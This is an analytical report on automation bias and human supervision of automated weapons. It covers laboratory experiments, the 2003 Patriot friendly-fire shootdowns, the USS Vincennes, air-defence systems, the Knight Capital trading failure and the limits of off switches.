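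When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3% of the time. Both groups almost never reversed it when the robot agreed. Students' first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but only 53.8% of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed. The online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The robot disagreed in only half of the trials, so accuracy fell less across the whole task.

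The robot's appearance mattered little. In the online experiment, people changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. Participants rated the robots as better at the task than themselves, and those who thought a robot was more intelligent changed their minds more often. Students who reversed their answers weren't fully convinced; they were about 49% confident beforehand and about 48% confident afterwards.

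These rates are far higher than the cadets', probably mainly because participants could not check the robot's claim. The symbol had vanished, and they had only a shaky memory of it. In the easier aircraft rounds, the identifying features were visible. Holbrook and colleagues also calculated their rates differently. They included reversals that corrected a mistake and divided by the number of disagreements, whereas Kahn and colleagues divided by larger sets of trials.

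Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. They designed it to make people uncertain, and the results are best read as showing what happens when a supervisor has no independent evidence. A person who approves strikes from a list of names without seeing the intelligence behind it might be in a similar position.

Participants were more reluctant to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so a robot could more easily persuade them not to kill than to kill. That is somewhat reassuring if the main worry is civilian deaths, but not for an air-defence crew, because holding fire may let a missile through.

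### Officers and serving personnel

Students and online volunteers have never been held responsible for a strike. There is less research on military personnel, and much of it measures attitudes.

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has surveyed American officers using conjoint experiments, which randomly vary the features of a described technology to find out which ones affect respondents' judgments. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported that officers may approve such technologies without trusting them, and called this a serious problem. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, found that service members had doubts about fighting alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a comparably strong enemy. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how it was regulated.

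A later article, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), examines AI that advises on strategy. It uses October 2023 data from officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who again weighed technical, operational and oversight considerations together. These surveys suggest that officers are selective about AI in principle, but they didn't test whether officers would accept a wrong identification. If officers do approve systems they distrust, distrust in a survey is a poor guide to what they will do at a console.

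An experiment with cadets shows a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. After advice to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but as a group those with the robot changed their choice about as often as the others.

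When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. The choice was about values, so neither recommendation was a wrong identification. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their choice because they were asked again. Still, months of working with the robot had not made the cadets resistant to its advice.

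According to an abstract quoted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, the experiments closest to real targeting found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to rely on the AI, despite widespread fears of automation bias. Researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The aversion was especially evident when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

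The study had many military participants and a realistic system, so its result deserves considerable weight. It is hard to claim after this that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But an officer might accept that the AI has correctly identified a fighter and still refuse the strike because a family lives next door. That would be sound judgement about the attack, but it would not show whether the officer could spot a wrong identification. Officers who are averse to the AI's recommendations on average may still be biased towards accepting them in some cases, for instance if they look less closely when a strike appears to carry little risk to civilians.

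### What time pressure does

None of the targeting experiments isolates the effect of time pressure. In the 2022 aircraft survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. The harder rounds gave people less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so either could have caused the increase. Holbrook and colleagues showed their photographs briefly but let participants take as long as they liked to decide.

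The clearest test comes from outside the military. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. Some people saw the AI's recommendation before answering, and others gave their own answer first. The main experiment had 316 participants, only some of whom had a timer for each puzzle. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were quicker and overrelied on it more often than people who answered first. Without the timer, that difference did not appear.

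When time is short, it therefore matters whether people answer before or after they see the advice. Participants in both the aircraft experiments and the drone simulations committed to an answer first, which is the safer order. An air-defence operator usually sees a track that the computer has already labelled, and may never form a separate view. If the puzzle result holds for targeting, the cadets' error rate would have been higher had they seen the AI's advice before answering.

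Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who relied on the AI too much in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. The others were more accurate with the AI's help than either people working alone or the AI by itself, but the heavy reliers were not. A unit's average rate of accepting wrong identifications can therefore hide large differences between operators.

### From the experiments to combat

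The rates in these studies don't predict how often a crew in combat would accept a wrong identification, partly because the advisers were wrong so often. The AI in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and Holbrook's robot disagreed at random. No military would knowingly buy a system that unreliable. A crew has far more reason to accept an answer from a system that is usually right, and Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions from such an aid.

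Real stakes could make people more careful, as the Israeli result suggests, but they could also make a crew that fears an incoming missile quicker to believe a hostile label. Professional operators know their equipment far better than a volunteer knows a set of aircraft silhouettes, but their radar may give them less to check than a picture of an aircraft's tail. Rank and procedure also matter. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even when the individual operator has no bias.

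The two studies' rates imply very different outcomes. Suppose an air-defence computer labels 10 friendly aircraft as hostile, and a person must approve each shot. If operators followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did (8.3%), they would approve fewer than one of the 10 attacks on average. If they gave way as often as Holbrook's online participants did when the robot disagreed, they would approve about seven. An official who promises that a person will check every target could cite either study. Only a test of the actual crew on the actual system, with wrong labels mixed in at a realistic rate, would show which study is closer to that crew's behaviour.

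Even that test would cover only a human in the loop. In all of these experiments, the participant had to answer before the program continued. A supervisor on the loop accepts a wrong identification by doing nothing, and none of these studies measured how often people do that.

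## What do the air-defence shootdowns show?

Air-defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons in war for decades, sometimes in the loop and sometimes on it. When crews shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators tried to reconstruct what the computer displayed and how the crew responded. In 2003, American Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and the usual explanation is that the crews trusted the machine too much. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, supposedly because its crew disregarded correct information from the machine. The records support the Patriot explanation better than the Vincennes one, but both leave out a good deal.

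### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public account of what went wrong with the system. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

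In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, and an operator in the loop authorizes each shot. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop and can halt an engagement. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders fighting a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

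When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control directly. Scientists soon disputed how well Patriot had performed, but the Army left the war confident in the system and kept relying on automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers and urged the Army's system and training developers to be cautious, by his own account without success.

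### A British Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry examined the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage and had statements from British and American witnesses. Its findings appear in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Tornado was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait, where a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the aircraft began to descend, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic friend-or-foe query to the aircraft's transponder and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

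The board found problems at almost every step. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and its crew had no warning of it. The battery's equipment for encrypted queries worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used.

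The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it must have seemed. According to the Ministry of Defence, the lack of a reply was one of the characteristics the computer used to identify hostile missiles, so anyone who took it as confirmation of the computer's label was counting the same evidence twice.

The board's list of contributory factors includes "Autonomous Patriot battery operation", which means that the battery was working without proper links to its battalion headquarters. It does not refer to automatic fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly if they had seen the wider picture of the airspace. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*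 (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes that the battery depended on the encrypted query alone to identify friendly aircraft, and the query failed.

The battery's operating mode is less clear. The Ministry of Defence reports that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person decided to fire. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode and implies that batteries were using it at the time, but he does not describe the launch itself. If the crew did authorize the shot, the people in the loop made an error of commission.

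The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew would not have had to spot the mistake themselves. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real. Their training had also focused on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms.

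Accounts differ on how long the crew had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier report on the Army's efforts to fit Patriot to the soldiers who use it, puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than 10 seconds. Hawley may be measuring a different interval, since he gives the figure as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, and the computer had not labelled the Tornado as one. The difference matters because the crew might have been able to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in 10 seconds.

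The two governments also emphasized different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. The British board accepted that the transponder had failed and that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

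### An American F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before a battery fired. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, this put a person back in the loop while the launchers were on standby.

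Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting was keeping them from firing. The first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it under pressure.

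The missile was a PAC-3, the newest type, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and the interceptor hit a nearby F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command gave a different version in a summary released in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also mistook it for a missile, and decided that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

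The accounts agree that people believed in a missile that wasn't there, but they disagree about what the computer had detected and whether anyone gave an order to fire. In Central Command's version, people in the loop made an error of commission, and each wrong report made the next one more believable. In Hawley's version, nobody meant to fire at that moment. Hawley had worked with the classified reports of the boards of inquiry, but he wrote *Patriot Wars* 14 years after the event, and his own 2007 account had described the F/A-18 as "misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". Central Command's summary was written sooner after the event but did not explain why the operators were fooled. Hawley's version is more detailed and explains how a safeguard could fail while everyone believed it was working, but it is not settled.

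An Army board of inquiry decided that the tactical director had enough evidence after the launch to terminate the engagement, and it recommended an official reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. Central Command's spokeswoman said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the director was apparently not reprimanded.

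Hawley's argument is more convincing than the board's if he is right about the order. To abort, the director would have had to realize before the interceptor arrived that his instruction had launched a missile, that the track was false and that a friendly aircraft was in danger. The board's criticism would be stronger if the command centre had knowingly ordered the launch, though even then its staff had reports from two batteries that the threat was real. Many weapons besides Patriot may also leave too little time for an abort to work.

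After this second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements in a joint campaign, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. Getting permission often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came, so the coalition never found out what harm the restriction would have caused.

### Why the crews trusted the system

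Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, later asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004 Hawley and his colleagues read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. In his 2007 report, Hawley traces the accidents to decisions others had made years before the war.

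Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, paying little attention to what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training did not cover this. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known errors, and nobody tested whether they could.

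Meanwhile, the Army made it harder for operators to do so. After 1991 it cut their training and put less experienced people in key positions. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army judged them ready for combat when they could perform the drills correctly. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley later concluded that, with a poorly trained crew, a weapon is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the official policy on human control. American air-defence systems had long been required to have "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, officials thought it required little more than a "warm body" at the console.

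This explanation fits the laboratory findings on automation bias, and Hawley had written his general warning 11 years before the accidents. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that it "predicted everything that happened". But he had no comparison group, so nobody knows what a better-trained crew would have done with the same screen.

Vane's remark about boredom also doesn't fit the Tornado case very well, because the crew were alert enough to notice the track, query it and fire in about a minute. Training them to doubt the symbol might have helped, but they would still have had no direct link to headquarters and no reply from the aircraft. Hawley's emphasis on trust and the British board's emphasis on missing information are both reasonable.

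### Did the USS Vincennes crew override correct data?

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking with weapons control. The crew concluded that the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, although Aegis showed it climbing throughout. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the aircraft and killed all 290 people on board.

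Some analysts therefore call this a case of "under-trust", which is close to algorithm aversion. Bode and Watts dispute the label in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They argue that the deciding factor was the complexity of people and machines working together.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published in 1988 as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*. Its findings contradicted much of what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. The comparison below comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

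| | First official account | Fogarty inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | 10,000 feet and climbing |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The inquiry supports part of the usual account. It found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*), and that Aegis had "performed as designed" (Bode and Watts).

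But the findings do not show that the crew saw the right answer and rejected it, as "overrode" suggests. Rogers's mistake was to trust his own staff, who told him that the aircraft was descending when the system displayed it climbing. Bode and Watts, citing the inquiry, write that the officer responsible for air defence would have seen it climbing if he had checked, but he didn't. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, one officer was criticised for not adequately verifying the information he passed to Rogers.

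Aegis may have contributed to that mistake. The system first labelled the airliner as track 4474. It then automatically changed the number to 4131, to match another American ship's, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have got information about an aircraft that really was descending. Bode and Watts take these details from press reports and later studies. The mix-up is a plausible but unproven explanation of the error.

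Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so the crew had no machine identification to override on the question that mattered most, and the inquiry treated that question as a matter for human judgement. The airliner was sending a civilian identification signal, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, but people aboard the Vincennes reported a military signal associated with Iranian F-14s. Correcting that error might not have prevented the shootdown. Crowe said that without the report of a military signal the aircraft would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

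The crew had reasons to expect an attack. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate USS Stark had decided not to engage an Iraqi aircraft, which then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy responded by giving commanders more freedom to fire first. Rogers made his decision about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, during a gun battle, with a crew that had never used Aegis in combat. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. Its pilot was probably not listening on those channels, but the crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility, as in the Tornado case.

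A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, received the same radar data through a data link but did not have Aegis. Its captain decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane and held fire. A crew could therefore reach the right answer from the available data, although the Sides was not the ship fighting gunboats. A fully automatic Aegis might still have shot down the airliner, because its data showed that the aircraft was climbing but not that it was civilian.

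### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

To find out whether such cases reflect a wider pattern, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. The catalogue covers short-range guns and missiles that protect ships and bases, longer-range systems such as Patriot, and defences against ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded how its automation had changed over time and, where they could, how quickly it responds and how many targets it can handle at once.

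Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had automated more of the work and left operators with a smaller but still very difficult role. In automatic mode, several short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target and abort an attack in that time. They conclude that human control over some targeting decisions has become "meaningless", and that decades of using these systems have led states to accept this as normal without debating it.

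The response times are good evidence that a person often can't check an individual target once the system is in automatic mode, but much weaker evidence of what crews do in practice. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and acknowledge that companies and governments may overstate or understate a system's abilities. They also point out that rules of engagement are mostly secret and that crews may not use a system's automatic mode. Having only six seconds also matters less if the system can fire only at incoming shells. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has accepted that two of the systems in the catalogue, Phalanx and Iron Dome, seem to stay within meaningful human control, because they target munitions in fairly controlled settings and a person can override them.

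Bode and Watts reply that the limits on these systems can still work in unpredictable ways, and their case studies of shootdowns support this claim. Besides the Vincennes and Patriot cases, they examine two airliners destroyed by Russian-made missiles. In July 2014 a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. The launcher seems to have been operating alone, without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it, so its crew probably knew little more about what they were shooting at than the Patriot crew did. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran with a Tor-M1 and killed 176 people. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq hours earlier, and its air defences were on high alert. The Tor-M1 can reportedly go from identifying a target to launching in eight seconds.

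Nobody outside the Buk's crew knows how much of its operation was automatic, so that case cannot show that automation was to blame. But a launcher cut off from its supporting radar is dangerous whether it is run automatically or by hand. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation and can question the system's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have failed at least the second requirement, through no fault of their own.

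### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles, and the other two were against the Tornado and the F/A-18. Hawley's 2007 report calls this 18% rate of friendly fire unacceptable. The rate is a fair measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, but it does not mean that Patriot misidentified 18% of the friendly aircraft it detected.

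McCarthy reports figures from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of operations, with 62 Patriot fire units in the region. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, or 0.005%. This isn't a true error rate either, because many of those flights may not have come near a Patriot battery, while others probably passed several. The board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

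Both figures are correct, because friendly flights far outnumbered the nine real missiles. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy one, and concluded that a mostly automatic system was unnecessary in those conditions. If Iraq had fired hundreds of missiles, the same two mistakes would have been a tiny fraction of the engagements, and the case for automatic fire would have been much stronger.

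Eleven engagements are also too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of friendly fire could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, and they were not random, because commanders changed the procedure after the Tornado shootdown. The number of incidents also depends on what counts as friendly fire. The Defense Science Board and CBS News, reporting at the time, both counted three cases involving Patriot, but Patriot missiles hit only two friendly aircraft, so the third case must have ended differently.

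A more basic limitation is that accident reports cover only failures. When an operator notices a wrong label and holds fire, there is usually no inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often Patriot crews have stopped a wrongful engagement. Without that count, it is impossible to say whether human supervision catches most of the machine's errors or hardly any.

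The accidents are better evidence of how supervision can fail than of how often it does. They show that a person at the console is not enough to prevent a wrongful attack, since someone was there every time. Hawley writes that specialists in human error, his own field, can predict quite well what kinds of mistakes a system will produce, but not when or how often. He had some confirmation a few years after the war, when the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the failings of 2003. Crews made the same kinds of friendly-fire errors, which he described as still "all-too-frequent".

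## Why does an off switch not guarantee that harm is prevented?

An off switch prevents harm only if the person supervising the weapon notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides to stop the attack, has the authority to do so, and acts in time. The system then has to carry out the command, and if it has already fired, there must be a way to recall or divert what it fired. Patriot operators could refuse a shot, halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight, yet in 2003 Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft.

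*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells a case in which the American crew of an F-15E met all these conditions over Serbia on 17 April 1999. The crew had launched a remotely steered weapon at a reported radar site. About 12 seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed an unmistakable church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

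The officer was already guiding the weapon by hand, so he was watching closely and had a working link to it. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon may have neither advantage.

### The chain of conditions

Suppose an autonomous weapon is about to attack the wrong target, and a person on the loop can stop it. The chances in this table are invented.

| What must happen | Chance, if every earlier step has succeeded |
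|---|---|
| The person notices that something is wrong | 0.8 |
| The person understands what is wrong | 0.8 |
| The person decides to stop the attack and has the authority to do so | 0.9 |
| The person acts in time | 0.7 |
| The system obeys | 0.99 |

The supervisor prevents the harm only if all five happen. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.99, or about 40%, even though the switch works 99% of the time. A perfect switch would barely change the result, but raising the chance of acting in time from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase it to about 51%.

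These figures assume that a timely command prevents all the harm. If the weapon has already fired and the crew can divert the munition only half the time, the chance of preventing the harm falls to about 20%.

Each chance in the table applies only when the earlier steps have succeeded, so testing each step separately may give the wrong numbers. A switch that works 99% of the time on a test range may do worse on a weapon that is already malfunctioning, because the same fault may also block the shutdown command. Scharre gives the example of an enemy who hacks a weapon to make it attack the wrong targets and lock out its operators. He notes that crews of today's supervised weapons are usually on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon and can disable it by hand. A remote supervisor has to rely on software.

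A person in the loop can avoid most of this chain by withholding approval. But an operator who approves the wrong target and then realizes the mistake has to abort the attack, and the whole chain applies.

### Seventeen seconds and nine rounds

The condition about acting in time can be written as an inequality:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to transmit the command < time left before the harm

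Transmission time includes any delay before the weapon responds. The weapon must respond to a veto before it fires, and to a deactivation command before its next shot. It may have to respond to an abort command well before impact, because the munition needs time to turn away or destroy itself.

Suppose a gun mistakenly opens fire on a friendly convoy, firing one round every 2 seconds. The supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice, 6 to work out that the vehicles are friendly and 4 to decide. The command takes another 2 seconds to reach the gun and stop it, so the gun stops after 17 seconds. By then it has fired nine rounds, the first at 0 seconds and the last at 16.

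Suppose a gun fires nine rounds by mistake before its supervisor switches it off. The supervisor has prevented 91 shots if the gun held 100 rounds, but none if it held only nine. Reacting faster to the firing could not have prevented the first shot. Someone would have had to notice the mistake before the gun fired, perhaps from the way it turned.

A faster switch would help very little. If the command took effect instantly, the gun would stop after 15 seconds and fire eight rounds instead of nine. An alarm that cut the time to notice the problem from 5 seconds to 1 would mean two fewer rounds fired. Diagnosis is the largest part of the delay in this example, and in real accidents it can take far longer than 6 seconds.

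When the cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators reacted within seconds. But according to Scharre, they took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. Some of their actions in the meantime were wrong in hindsight. On Apollo 13, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and the ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the cause of the strange instrument readings.

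A gun crew may not need a complete diagnosis, because ceasing fire is a good response to many faults. But the crew has to know that the gun is firing at the wrong target. Stopping a gun that is correctly shooting at an incoming missile could be disastrous, so crews have good reason to check first, even though checking takes time.

### Damage grows with the delay

Scharre uses this delay to compare the risks of different weapons. He defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do if it failed, before a person corrected it. This depends on what the weapon attacks, how much explosive it uses, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long the correction takes. A weapon that is unlikely to fail can therefore still be very dangerous if it can make many attacks before anyone stops it.

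He compares three weapons that hunt radars and supposes that all three have the same flaw in their targeting software. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. If it hits the wrong target, the operator can decline to launch another. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each one can hit only one target, but operators may be unable to recall those already launched. The third weapon, a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and chooses its own targets, could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

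Scharre sees the human supervisor as a "fail-safe", someone who may not prevent the first wrongful attack but can keep it from leading to many more. The supervisor can do this only with enough time to intervene. Scharre compares two self-driving cars that both have a steering wheel and a brake. An attentive person in a slow car can do some good with them, but giving an inattentive passenger the ability to take over in dense traffic at highway speed is "merely the illusion of control".

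Scharre thinks human involvement kept the two Patriot shootdowns from turning into mass friendly fire, and suggests that a fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the Tornado mistake many times. That is plausible, since the conditions behind the mistake were not especially rare. A day after the Tornado shootdown, he reports, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone. But this incident also reflects poorly on the Patriot's supervisors, because it was the pilot who ended the encounter.

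Delay in switching off a weapon matters most when the weapon can keep attacking, and much less when one engagement does all the harm. A single missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, so switching off the launcher afterwards could not have saved anyone on board.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In stock markets, losses can build up quickly while people try to regain control of an automated system. Scharre discusses the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when an index of large American companies lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Automated trading seems at least to have worsened the fall, but the causes are disputed. The case of the American broker Knight Capital, which lost control of its trading system in 2012, is easier to follow because the fault was in a single company's system.

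Knight used software called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled its case against the company. Knight agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the SEC's main findings.

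A few days earlier, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once activated this code, so the new orders switched it back on. Knight had also moved the function that signaled to the old code that an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares.

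People at Knight had several chances to catch the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large and growing position in one of the company's accounts. But that account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new trades came from. Their monitoring software lagged when trading was heavy, and it didn't show the limits Knight had set for each account.

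The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made matters worse, because the old code then ran on those servers too.

Knight's staff noticed the problem long before they stopped it. The SEC found that the company lacked adequate procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the router before looking for the fault would probably have saved a great deal of money. Without a rule telling them to do this, staff had to weigh an unexplained fault against the cost of interrupting customers' trades.

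Knight had advantages that a weapons crew may lack. Nobody was attacking it, it had most of an hour, and it could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, although at a loss. After the flash crash, regulators adopted "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Scharre points out that no outside authority can pause a war like this, so militaries would have to build their own safeguards.

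### The South African gun accident

On 12 October 2007, a computerized anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a training exercise at Lohatlha in the Northern Cape, killing nine South African soldiers and injuring 15 other people. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that the gun had fired a burst lasting one-eighth of a second. The gun was one of eight standing in a line, 20 metres apart, and technicians had just finished repairing it.

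If Lekota was right about how long the burst lasted, no supervisor could have stopped it after it began, because a person typically needs about a fifth of a second to react even to a simple signal they expect.

Early press reports differed. IOL's *9 killed in army horror* reported that the gun was believed to have jammed, and that it had emptied two 250-round magazines by the time the soldiers were dead. The two accounts can't both be right, because 500 rounds in one-eighth of a second is 4,000 rounds a second, far beyond any gun of this kind.

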